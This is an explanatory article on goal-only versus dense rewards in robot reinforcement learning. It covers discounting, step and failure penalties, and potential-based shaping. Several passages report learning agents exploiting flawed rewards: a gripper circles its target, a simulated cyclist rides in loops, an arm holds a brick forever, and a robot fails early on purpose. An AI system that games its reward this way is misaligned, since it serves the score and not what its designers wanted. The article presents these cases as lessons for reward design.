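# Goal-only rewards for robots: specifying a task by its goal when step-by-step rewards are hard to design

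## How a reward tells a robot what to do

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task through trial and error. Instead of programming the movements, the designer writes a reward, a rule that scores each moment of the machine's behaviour with a number. A learning algorithm then adjusts the behaviour to make the total score as high as possible. Engineers have used such methods on physical robots since the 1990s. The early tasks were simple, with few possible situations and movements, according to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026). Harder tasks became possible later, with neural networks.

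A goal-only reward, which most papers call sparse or binary, depends only on whether the robot has reached the goal. A dense reward also scores the steps in between, for example by how close the robot is to the goal. A goal-only reward is easier to write, but the robot usually learns more slowly from it.

The Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, a practice task in a widely used library of simulated environments, illustrates the difference. Its small robot arm has two links and two hinges and moves in a flat plane. One end is attached to a fixed pivot. The other end, the fingertip, has to reach a target that appears in a new random place each time.

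### The loop between arm and algorithm

At every step, the learning algorithm receives an observation, which is the information it has about the current situation. For this arm, the observation is ten numbers: the sine and cosine of each joint angle, the speed at which each joint is turning, the two coordinates of the target, and the horizontal and vertical gap between fingertip and target. The algorithm then chooses an action, which is two numbers between -1 and 1, one for the torque (turning force) at each joint. The arm moves for a fiftieth of a second, the algorithm receives a new observation and a reward, and the loop repeats.

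The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and before training its internal settings are arbitrary, so the arm flails. Learning means changing those settings. The designer controls the policy only indirectly, mostly by choosing the reward.

One attempt at the task is called an episode. In the Farama Foundation's version, an episode lasts 50 steps, or one second of simulated time. The environment then resets: the arm returns to roughly its starting position and the target moves somewhere else. A simulator does this instantly, but with a physical robot, a person or machine has to put the objects back.

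### Return, discount and value

A reward applies to a single step, but the algorithm's objective is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. This matters even for a simple arm, because the best route to a target may begin by swinging the fingertip away from it, and an algorithm that maximised only the next reward would not choose that first move.

Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 for reaching its target and nothing before that. In an example of this case from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84. Without the discount, both arrivals would be worth 1, and the reward would not favor the quicker one.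 If the factor is too small, however, later rewards count for too little. At 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the reward for reaching the target has no influence on an arm that is still several steps away.

A value function is a learned prediction of the return still to come from a given situation. Many algorithms learn it using the fact that the return from now on equals this step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. After each step, the algorithm compares its prediction for the old situation with the reward it just received plus its discounted prediction for the new situation. If the two differ, it moves the old prediction towards the new figure. It then shifts the policy towards actions that lead to situations with high predicted returns. Both changes depend on differences between these figures, so the choice of reward strongly affects how fast the robot learns.

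### The same arm under two rewards

The Farama Foundation's arm has a dense reward by default. At each step, the reward is the negative of the distance in metres between the fingertip and the target, minus a small penalty for large torques. A goal-only reward for the same arm could be 1 when the fingertip enters the target, which would end the episode, and 0 at every earlier step.

Designers do swap rewards this freely. The Farama Foundation also publishes a reaching task for a larger robot arm, the Fetch, in both versions. The goal-only version is the default, and a researcher who wants the dense one adds "Dense" to the task's name. For the two-joint arm, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a dense reward with two goal-only ones. One of the goal-only rewards comes from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a standard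 set of simulated control tasks. This reward is 1 for every step the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two attempts both fail. In the first, the arm swings the right way and the fingertip averages about 5 centimetres from the target over the episode. In the second, the arm swings the wrong way and the fingertip averages 30 centimetres from the target. Ignoring the torque deduction, the dense reward gives the first attempt a return of -2.5 and the second a return of -15, so the algorithm can tell that the first was better. Each step that brings the fingertip closer also earns a better reward than the step before it, so the algorithm can make dozens of useful comparisons within a single failed attempt of 50 steps.

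Both attempts return 0 under the goal-only reward. The algorithm learns only that these fifty pairs of torques did not lead to the target, which is true of most sequences it could have tried early in training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes the net on the right. A person learns a good deal from the miss, but a standard algorithm learns little more than that this sequence of movements does not score.

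Once the arm has reached the target a few times, the algorithm comes to predict a return of 1 for the situation just before arrival, 0.99 for the one a step earlier, about 0.98 for the one before that, and so on back along the route. With enough arrivals from enough directions, the value function rates situations by how many steps they are from the target. It now rates a near miss above a wide one, although the reward for both is still 0. In effect, the algorithm has learned a measure of progress much like the one the designer of the dense reward wrote in advance, but it could do so only after the arm had succeeded several times.

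A robot can collect a hand-written reward for closeness just by staying near the target. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) describes a simulated two-segment arm that was first given a positive reward that grew as the gripper neared the target. The gripper learned to circle the target, collecting a large reward without ever reaching it. The designers then multiplied this reward by a second term, the distance gained or lost by the latest move, so that moving away while close to the target brought a large penalty. This is one episode from early experiments on one arm, so it doesn't show how often dense rewards go wrong. It does show that fixing one can take work, since someone had to watch the arm, work out why circling earned so much reward, and write another term.

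### Exploration, and why the returns have to differ

An algorithm can only compare actions it has tried, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are unknown. In robotics, this often means adding random noise to the torques the policy would otherwise choose. Some exploration has to continue after the first success, because an arm that only repeats the roundabout path it first found to the target will never discover the direct one. But every experiment risks a worse attempt than the best path already known, so algorithms have to balance exploring with repeating that path.

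Under the dense reward, the robot can learn from its first movement, because any movement changes the fingertip's distance from the target and so the reward. Under the goal-only reward, it has nothing to learn from until random movement brings the fingertip into the target. This is not hard for the two-joint arm if the target is large. As the target shrinks, the arm reaches it by chance less often, even though the goal-only rule is just as short.

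Andrychowicz and colleagues devised a puzzle that shows how quickly the chance of reaching a goal by luck shrinks as a task grows. It has a row of switches, each on or off, and a target pattern that changes from one episode to the next. Each action flips one switch, an episode allows as many flips as there are switches, and the reward is -1 at every step until the pattern matches. A standard algorithm could learn the task with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, and Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that beyond that size standard algorithms are bound to fail because they will never see any reward other than -1. Better exploration does not help, because the algorithm already visits many different patterns and there are too many to search. A dense reward based on the number of wrong switches solves the puzzle, because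 almost every flip then raises or lowers the reward.

A reward that is the same at every step can still teach a robot, because the return, the total reward over an episode, depends on how long the episode lasts. If the reward is -1 per step and the episode ends when the arm reaches its goal, an arm that arrives after 20 steps has a return of -20, which is better than the -45 of an arm that takes 45 steps. Vasan and colleagues treat this step-penalty reward as an extreme form of sparse reward because only the totals differ in an informative way. Until the arm starts reaching the goal, however, every episode runs to its time limit and has the same total. The algorithm learns to predict that total correctly, but no action looks better than any other.

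### Simulation and the physical arm

Long runs of uninformative failure are easier to tolerate in a simulator, which is one reason so much of this research takes place there. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), simulated training is safe and efficient, scales to large amounts of data, and lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly, which the randomness of the physical world rules out. But a simulator only approximates real physics, so behaviour learned there may not work on a real robot. Developers therefore often train in simulation first and then fine-tune for the real robot, an approach described for a general audience in *Robot Teach Thyself*, from Communications of the ACM.

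Andrychowicz and colleagues encountered the gap after training a simulated Fetch arm with a goal-only reward to pick up a box and move it to a given point. When they ran the policy on the physical robot without further training, it succeeded in two of five trials. The simulator had always supplied the exact position of the box, but the real robot had to estimate it from camera images, and the policy could not handle small errors. After the team retrained it in simulation with errors of about a centimetre added to the observations, it succeeded in all five trials. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, but it seems clear that errors in the estimated position caused the earlier failures.

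Training directly on a physical robot avoids the mismatch but brings other difficulties. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, rebuilt the two-joint reaching task on a UR5, a lightweight industrial arm. A simulator pauses while the computer works out the next action, but the real arm keeps moving, so each action responds to a slightly outdated observation. When untrained policies explored by commanding joint positions directly, the arm moved violently and triggered emergency stops, so the team switched to velocity commands with strict limits on speed and acceleration.

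Their training run took about three hours. Practice took up 100 minutes of that, or 150,000 steps in four-second episodes, and resets and other pauses between attempts took up the rest. The conditions favoured fast learning because the task was easy, the reward was dense and based on distance, and nobody had to put objects back between attempts.

For the two-joint arm, a designer gains little by leaving out the dense reward, because the distance formula fits on one line. No such formula is readily available for a robot that has to fold a shirt or hand someone a cup. Andrychowicz and colleagues object to reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning, because it requires expertise in both reinforcement learning and the particular task, and because it fails when nobody knows in advance what good behaviour would look like. Naming only the goal spares the designer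 that work, but some or all of it may shift elsewhere. A sensor or person may have to recognise success, and the algorithm must reach the goal by luck before it can learn from it. Training may also take hours of failed attempts on a physical machine and require patience from the people who take part.

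## The forms of a goal-only reward and what each one asks for

A designer who uses a goal-only reward has to choose its form. Researchers use at least five forms, and two of them can rank the same pair of behaviours in opposite orders. In the table, T is the step at which the robot reaches the goal and γ (gamma) is the discount factor.

| Form | Reward | Return for arriving at step T | What the designer supplies |
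|---|---|---|---|
| Unit reward | 1 on arrival, which ends the episode; 0 before that | γᵀ | A success test and a discount factor |
| Reward for every step at the goal | 1 at each step spent at the goal, 0 elsewhere | γᵀ/(1 − γ), if the robot stays for good | A success test that runs at every step |
| Step penalty | −1 at each step until arrival, which ends the episode | −T | A success test, and no other way for the episode to end |
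| Step penalty with failure penalty | The same, plus −C if the episode ends in failure | −T (failing at step T gives −T − C) | A success test, a failure test and a value for C |
| Discounted probability of being at the goal | (1 − γ) times the probability of being at the goal | γᵀ, if the robot is sure to arrive then and stay | An example of the goal state |

The unit reward is the simplest of these forms. *ExToken* (2026) assumes only a success-or-failure score at the end of each episode. It trains vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

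Rewarding every step at the goal ranks behaviors the same way as the unit reward, as long as the robot can stay at the goal. If it can't, the ranking may flip. With a discount factor of 0.9, an arm that swings through its target at step 2 and never returns earns 0.81, while an arm that arrives at step 10 and stays earns about 3.5. Under the unit reward, the same arms earn 0.81 and 0.35. Rewarding every step therefore suits a robot that has to hold a pose, but not one that has to ring a doorbell, which would learn to keep the button pressed.

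The step penalty has the opposite weakness, because the episode ends on arrival and nothing rewards the arm for stopping there. Vasan and colleagues therefore count an arrival only if the fingertip is almost at rest. To keep time limits from cutting the sum of penalties short, they move an arm that runs out of time to a new starting position, keep the same target and continue the sum. They also add a penalty for each reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385.

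The last form in the table replaces the success test with a goal state. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the reward as the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. Summed over time, this becomes (1 − γ)(p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …), where pₜ is the probability of being at the goal at step t. The sum is the probability of finding the robot at the goal if it has a 1 − γ chance of being stopped at each step. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) describes the objective more simply, as maximising the time spent at the goal. Both papers estimate the probability with contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from other states.

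A goal state can be a photograph. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023), the current state and the goal are both camera images, so the designer needs only a picture of the finished task. But a picture also specifies details that may not matter, such as where the arm is resting. The designer can limit the comparison to part of the scene, such as the position of one block, but then someone has to choose that part and measure it.

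### Discounting and risk

Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 10 steps or a shortcut through a door that is equally likely to be open or shut. The shortcut takes 2 steps if the door is open and 20 if it is shut, so it averages 11. Under the step penalty, the safe route is better, with a return of −10 compared with an expected −11 for the shortcut. Under the unit reward with a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is better. Its expected return is the average of 0.9² (0.810) and 0.9²⁰ (0.122), which is 0.466, while the safe route's return is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349.

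This happens because γᵀ falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Compared with arriving at step 10, arriving at step 2 gains 0.46, but arriving at step 20 loses only 0.23, so uncertainty about the arrival time raises the average. Economists have studied the same effect in people. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) shows that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk seeking when a prize is fixed but its date is random. In the paper's experiment, almost all subjects violated this rule. They were choosing rewards for themselves, not instructing a robot, but the result suggests that many designers would not want the gamble that the unit reward favours.

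The discount factor causes the disagreement, not the minus sign. If the designer discounts the step penalty too, the penalty's return becomes −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This is the unit reward's return minus 1, multiplied by a positive constant, so it ranks every pair of routes as the unit reward does. In the example, the safe route now scores −6.5 and the shortcut −5.3.

This matters in practice because algorithms often discount even when the task's definition does not. Vasan and colleagues define their task without a discount but train with a factor of 0.99. At that setting, the safe route in the example still scores higher than the shortcut, 0.904 to 0.899, and the ranking changes between 0.97 and 0.98. But if every route takes ten times as many steps, the shortcut scores higher even at 0.99, by 0.476 to 0.366. The safe route then takes 100 steps, which a robot that acts 25 times a second completes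 in only four seconds.

The difference matters more when a robot can get trapped. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) considers robots that could fall down a staircase or a steep slope and never reach the goal. It shows that with an undiscounted step penalty, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is, because a robot that gets stuck accumulates penalties forever. With discounting, neither the step penalty nor the unit reward guarantees this. Suppose the shortcut now takes 2 steps half the time and otherwise leaves the robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs. With the unit reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.405, still more than the safe route's 0.349.

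The effect of discounting on risk depends on whether failure carries its own penalty or only means missing the goal, so heavier discounting does not always make a robot more reckless. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) computed the best routes across a simulated grid where wind could push the agent off a cliff, and falling brought a large explicit penalty. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.7 the best route stayed well away from the edge, and at 0.99 it was shorter and riskier. Under heavy discounting, the nearby cliff penalty kept most of its weight while the distant goal lost most of its own.

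### When failing early is the best plan

The step penalty works only if success gives a smaller total penalty than any other way of ending the episode. Suppose a robot carrying a tray receives a reward of −1 per step. It can drop the tray at step 5, which ends the episode with a return of −5, or keep trying for 40 steps, which gives a return of −40 even if it succeeds. An algorithm that maximises the return will learn to drop the tray.

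A failure penalty, C, can fix this. Dropping the tray now returns −5 − C. Carrying on returns −40 − (1 − p)C on average, since the robot receives the penalty only if the attempt fails. Carrying on is therefore better when C exceeds 35/p.

The required C depends on p, which changes as the robot learns. For a robot that succeeds half the time, any C above 70 is enough. For a beginner that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, C has to exceed 3,500. With a smaller penalty, the beginner may learn to fail early and never get the practice it needs. A very high C seems safer, and current robot training uses one. For example, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which trains a robot with a method called RECAP, combines the step penalty with a large constant for failure. But a high C may also make the best policy very slow, because at 3,500, one more percentage point of success is worth 35 extra steps.

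How large C should be depends partly on how bad failure is. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld compare two cases in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such tasks). A music fan who might miss a concert loses at most the price of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be a better choice than a private jet. Climbers on Everest can treat death as an infinite penalty. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so the plans can't be ranked by expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues propose choosing the plans with the highest chance of success and, among those, the ones with the lowest cost. For the finite case, they let the agent give up and take the penalty whenever reaching the goal would cost more, so a designer who sets a finite C is also deciding when the robot should stop trying.

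There is some evidence that how well negative rewards work depends on the ways an episode can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents in simulated grids with rewards a network had learned from demonstrations. Negative rewards worked best when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were several ways, they gave shorter episodes than neutral rewards but also a lower success rate. These rewards were learned, unlike a hand-written −1, but they create the same incentive to end the episode.

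Another remedy, which doesn't require choosing C, is to penalize an episode that ends early for its unused steps, as *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) does. If this penalty applied only to failures, dropping the tray at step 5 would give a return of −40, so the robot would gain nothing by dropping it early. The continuing count that Vasan and colleagues use also removes the incentive to fail early, as long as the penalty for a reset is larger than the penalty for the steps it avoids.

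### Why step penalties can speed up exploration

With the same discount, the unit reward and the step penalty favour the same final behaviour, but a robot may learn it at very different speeds. Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved this for Q-learning in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports their result. Q-learning keeps a table of the predicted return for each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. If all predictions start at zero, the number of steps needed to learn from a unit reward can grow exponentially with the number of situations. With a step penalty, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of situations.

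The difference arises because every prediction starts at zero. Under the unit reward, an action that misses the goal leaves its prediction at zero, so all actions stay tied and the robot moves at random. Under the step penalty, trying an action once lowers its prediction to −1. Untried actions in the same situation are still at zero, so the robot tries one of those next. Predictions keep falling in places the robot has already explored, so it moves on to places it has explored less.

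In one example, a robot is in a corridor of 20 positions, where one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, it needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million actions on average. At 40 positions, it needs about 2.2 trillion. With a step penalty, the limit on the number of actions only quadruples when the corridor doubles in length.

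Koenig and Simmons state their assumptions in a companion paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993). Every action has a fixed result, the robot always knows exactly which situation it is in, and it can reach any situation from any other. A real robot arm with noisy sensors and continuous joint angles meets few of these conditions.

Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated row of 60 positions, with a discount factor of 0.95, and the step penalty again led to faster learning. The smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best was about 0.0024 under the unit reward and 0.0485 under the step penalty. The second is roughly 20 times larger, which matches the constant from the earlier formula, 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A larger difference is easier to detect when the predictions contain errors.

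The exploration effect depends on the starting predictions as much as on the reward. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, compare the starting prediction with the return from never reaching the goal, which is 0 for the unit reward and −10 for the step penalty at a discount factor of 0.9. The robot searches systematically if predictions start above that return, and wanders if they start equal to it. If they start below it, the places the robot has already visited look best, so it keeps going back to them. A designer can therefore keep the unit reward and start the predictions slightly above zero. In a simulated pendulum task, raising them from 0 to 0.1 made learning easier. In a maze, higher starting values led to an earlier first success, but the robot kept exploring afterwards and took longer routes in later trials.

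Neural networks complicate this, because changing the prediction for one situation also changes it for similar ones the robot has never visited. Some of the benefit seems to remain. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated car out of a valley when its engine was too weak to climb directly. Finding the goal was the main obstacle with the unit reward, but not with the step penalty. On the two-joint arm, however, Vasan and colleagues found that learning was slower and less steady with the step penalty than with a reward for every step in the target. The comparison isn't exact, since only the step-penalty version required the arm to arrive nearly at rest. Still, a designer can't assume that learning will be faster with the step penalty.

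### Walking, spilling and partial success

Some tasks, such as walking continuously, have no end point. A robot doing such a task would never earn a unit reward, and its step penalties would never end. Rewarding every time step spent at the goal works better here. Matignon and colleagues did this for the pendulum, which earned 1 for each step within 45 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise. A walking robot could similarly earn 1 whenever it is upright and moving at the right speed. This rule gives no credit for near misses, but the goal is now an ongoing behaviour, so the designer has to define which gaits count. The designer could instead reward reaching a spot ten metres away, which is easy to test, but a robot that crawled there would also earn the reward.

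A success test at the end of a task can check a side condition, such as not spilling, only if breaking it leaves a trace. If a robot has to bring a cup of coffee without spilling, the test can require that the cup is on the table and still full, but a robot that nearly hit someone on the way would also pass. A robot that spills one drop also fails as completely as one that empties the cup, so after the first drop it has no reason to save the rest.

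The designer can instead give the side condition its own penalty. Sowerby and colleagues use a grid with lava in which each step gives a reward of −0.04, reaching the goal gives +1 and entering the lava gives −1. These values determine how long a detour is worth taking to reduce the risk of entering the lava, and the designer can't derive them from the goal alone. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) made the general point that goals alone are not enough for planning systems to choose between actions.

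When outcomes come in degrees, a goal-only reward needs a cut-off for success. For robot soccer, McMillen (2006) includes the running score and the time left in the description of the situation and gives a reward only at the end, 1 for reaching the desired score and −1 for missing it. A 1–0 win is then worth as much as a 5–0 win, which is right for a league match. A cut-off is less suitable for wiping a table. If success means removing 95% of the crumbs, a robot that removes 94% scores the same as one that never moved. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) warns for similar reasons that strict goal satisfaction may be too restrictive a measure of good behaviour.

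### Turning any reward into a goal

In 2026, Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues proved in *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* that any problem of maximising a discounted reward can be rewritten as a problem of reaching a goal, with the same best policy, so these limits are not mathematical.

This construction first rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then adds two artificial end states, one for success and one for failure. At each step, the robot continues as before with probability γ, the discount factor. Otherwise the episode ends, and the rescaled reward for that step is the probability that it ends in success. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is 0.7, the robot has a 90% chance of continuing, a 7% chance of success and a 3% chance of failure.

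To succeed at a given step, the robot has to get through all the earlier steps without stopping, then stop at that step and win the draw. The sum of these chances over all steps is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where rₜ is the expected reward at step t. This is the original discounted return times a constant, so the policy most likely to reach the success state also has the highest return.

The converted problem can be harder to learn. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* tests it on a small grid with a cliff, where the reward is 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere and −100 for stepping off. Ordinary Q-learning on the original rewards soon succeeded every time, while four goal-reaching methods struggled to match it on the converted version. Rescaling turns the −1 into 0.99, so an episode that stops on an ordinary square still counts as a success 99 times in 100, and the learner has to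 distinguish that from certain success at the goal. Hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the robot did reach as if it had been the goal, didn't help, because the robot never visits the artificial end states. The converted version did better in a simulated swim up a river, where goal-reaching Q-learning matched or beat ordinary Q-learning on longer rivers.

The conversion doesn't make the task any easier to specify. For the two-joint arm with its distance-based reward, the new goal is a success state that the arm enters at random, with a probability that rises as the fingertip approaches the target. Someone still has to write the distance formula that sets this probability. No camera could recognise the success state, because it corresponds to no particular position of the arm. For a robot that folds shirts, the designer would still have to decide how much reward to give for a half-folded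 sleeve.

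## What a dense reward demands of its designer

A designer who wants to give credit for partial progress has to decide what counts as progress, how to measure it and how much each part is worth. Popov, Heess and colleagues made these decisions in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) for a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned the task with a reward that had five terms, but it learned nothing from a goal-only reward, because random movement hardly ever produces a grasp followed by a stack.

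| Term | Condition | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the first brick | Rises as the fingers approach it | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reaching | The fingers are in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Distance to the stack | Rises as the held brick approaches the second one | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

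Popov and colleagues also tried leaving out reward terms. With only the grasping and stacking terms, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. With an added reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but never went on to stack. When every episode began with both bricks on the table, the arm learned the whole task only with all five terms.

### Terms, weights and stages

Several earlier versions of this reward failed. In one, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In another, it flipped the brick over, because the grasping term used the wrong reference point on the brick. In a third, it held the brick and never stacked it, because it stopped earning the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking reward.

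That last failure is easy to produce with reasonable-looking numbers. Suppose holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, placing it takes five steps that earn nothing, and a stacked brick then earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the brick forever is worth 2.5 and a successful placement is worth 5.9, so an arm that can stack reliably should stack. But if a failed placement loses the brick for good, an arm that succeeds less than 42% of the time earns more on average by holding. Almost every arm is below that success rate early in training. The designer could lower the reward for holding, but that would also weaken the incentive to learn to grasp.

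Units matter too. The Farama Foundation's reward for the two-joint arm combines a distance in metres with a torque penalty. Changing only the distance to centimetres would make the distance term 100 times larger, and the torque penalty would hardly matter. Distance and torque have no natural common scale, so the designer has to choose how to weight them, usually by watching what the arm does.

The designer also needs a way to measure the quantities each reward term uses. In simulation, Popov and colleagues could read off the exact position and orientation of both bricks. They note that a real robot would need extra equipment to get this information. A goal-only reward depends only on whether the bricks are stacked, which may be simpler to measure.

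Rewards for harder tasks can be very long. In ManiSkill2, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, the hand-written dense reward for opening a cabinet door takes more than 100 lines of code. Its terms include the distance from hand to handle, the gripper's angle compared with a list of suitable grasps, the door's speed and how far the door has opened. Each term needs one to four adjustable numbers, for more than 20 in total. The designers spent over a month on this reward, and in a code comment the programmer wonders whether one of the limits is wrong.

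This reward also has to account for the change from one stage to the next. While the door is opening, the robot earns up to 1.5 for moving it quickly. Once the door is open enough, the robot should stop, but it would then lose that 1.5, so the code adds 1.5 to the reward for the next stage. Without this correction, the reward would drop in the same way that kept Popov and colleagues' arm from stacking.

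A designer who can list the stages of a task has much less to write if each stage needs only a yes-or-no test instead of a score for every movement within it. For the cabinet, one test checks whether the robot has gripped the handle, another checks whether the door is open enough, and the task's own success test covers the end. The two new tests take seven lines and have one adjustable number, though this slightly understates the work because one line calls a grasp check that someone else had already written. The tests give no guidance on how to get from one stage to the next. In the method that uses them, a network learns that part of the reward from successful and failed attempts, with the help of 200 demonstrations by an agent that could already open the doors.

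### When distance misleads

Even the two-joint arm's one-line distance formula can mislead. Suppose a board stands between the fingertip and the target. An arm that moves straight towards the target ends up pressed against the board, with its fingertip 10 centimetres from the target. To get around the board, it first has to move the fingertip out to about 30 centimetres from the target.

With the distance reward, an arm pressing against the board receives −0.1 per step, or −5 over an episode of 50 steps. If the detour takes 15 steps at an average distance of 25 centimetres, its total reward is −3.75, and the remaining 35 steps add 0. The detour scores better overall, but nearly every step of it scores worse than staying at the board. An arm that tries the first few steps and turns back learns only that moving away lowers its reward.

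If the episode lasts only 30 steps, the total penalty for pressing against the board is 3, while the penalty for the detour is still 3.75. The distance reward now makes pressing against the board the best policy, so better exploration or longer training can't help. Under a unit reward, going round the board would still be the best policy, although the algorithm would have to find the detour by luck.

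The designer could instead measure the distance along the route around the board. For a single moving point, this is simple geometry. But the arm's elbow can hit the board too, so a correct measure has to account for every position the whole arm can pass through. To compute it, the designer would have to solve much of the problem the robot was supposed to learn to solve.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

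Instead of rewarding closeness, a designer might give a bonus for every move toward the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, shows how this can go wrong. A bicycle is on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. With a bonus of 3 for moving forward, a forward move gives 2, while a backward move still gives −1. Riding forward and back again therefore adds 1 to the total reward, so without discounting the rider can always get more by delaying arrival.

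Discounting can hide this flaw. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and riding back and forth forever is worth about 51. With a factor of 0.999, going straight to the goal is worth about 106 and riding back and forth is worth about 501. A designer who tested the bonus at 0.99 would find nothing wrong with it.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a bicycle. In their account, which Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

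Ng, Harada and Russell solve this by taking the bonus back when the robot moves away again. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that should be higher for more promising situations. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a forward move adds 3 to the reward and a backward move subtracts 3. Riding forward and back again then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

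The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. For three steps, with each bonus discounted according to when it arrives, the sum is:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, however long the episode is. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, the final state's term is also 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that starting point changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy for some task.

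A designer can easily lose this guarantee by accident. If an episode stops at a time limit and the final potential isn't 0, the robot keeps some credit for its final position, so stopping near the target can compete with reaching it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the robot learns. Suppose the designer of the arm behind the board starts with a unit reward for reaching the goal and adds a shaping term whose potential is minus the distance to the goal. The best policy is still to go round the board. But the first moves of the detour lower the potential, so the arm may spend a long time at the board before it finds the way round.

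Learning is easiest when the potential equals the optimal value function, which is the return that the best policy would earn from each situation. If a robot in a corridor is n steps from its goal and each step carries a penalty of 1, the optimal value is −n. A step forward earns −1 − (n − 1) + n, which is 0. A step back earns −1 − (n + 1) + n, which is −2. The robot no longer has to look ahead, because the best move always earns 0 and a wrong move earns less. But anyone who could write down this potential would already know how far every situation is from the goal, and could program the robot to take steps that reduce that distance.

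Designers therefore use estimates. In one example Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The designer estimates the number of moves remaining by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8. In another, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the estimate is based on how many flags are left and how long the full route should take. These estimates are good because the person who wrote them understood the grid. It's much harder to estimate how many steps a robot needs to fold a shirt, especially when the shirt is in a heap.

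Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its predictions. This is a more informed version of starting all predictions slightly above zero, as Matignon and colleagues did. With potential-based shaping, the designer therefore supplies a first guess at the value function, and if the guess is wrong, the learner has to correct it through experience.

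Potential-based shaping may not speed up learning much on a real control problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with it than with ordinary bonuses. But the shaping was less sensitive to how the designer scaled the terms, which could save some of the work of choosing weights.

### How designers work in practice

Few designers seem to base their rewards on this theorem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 used reward shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues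 examined eight of the 13 closely, and none discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

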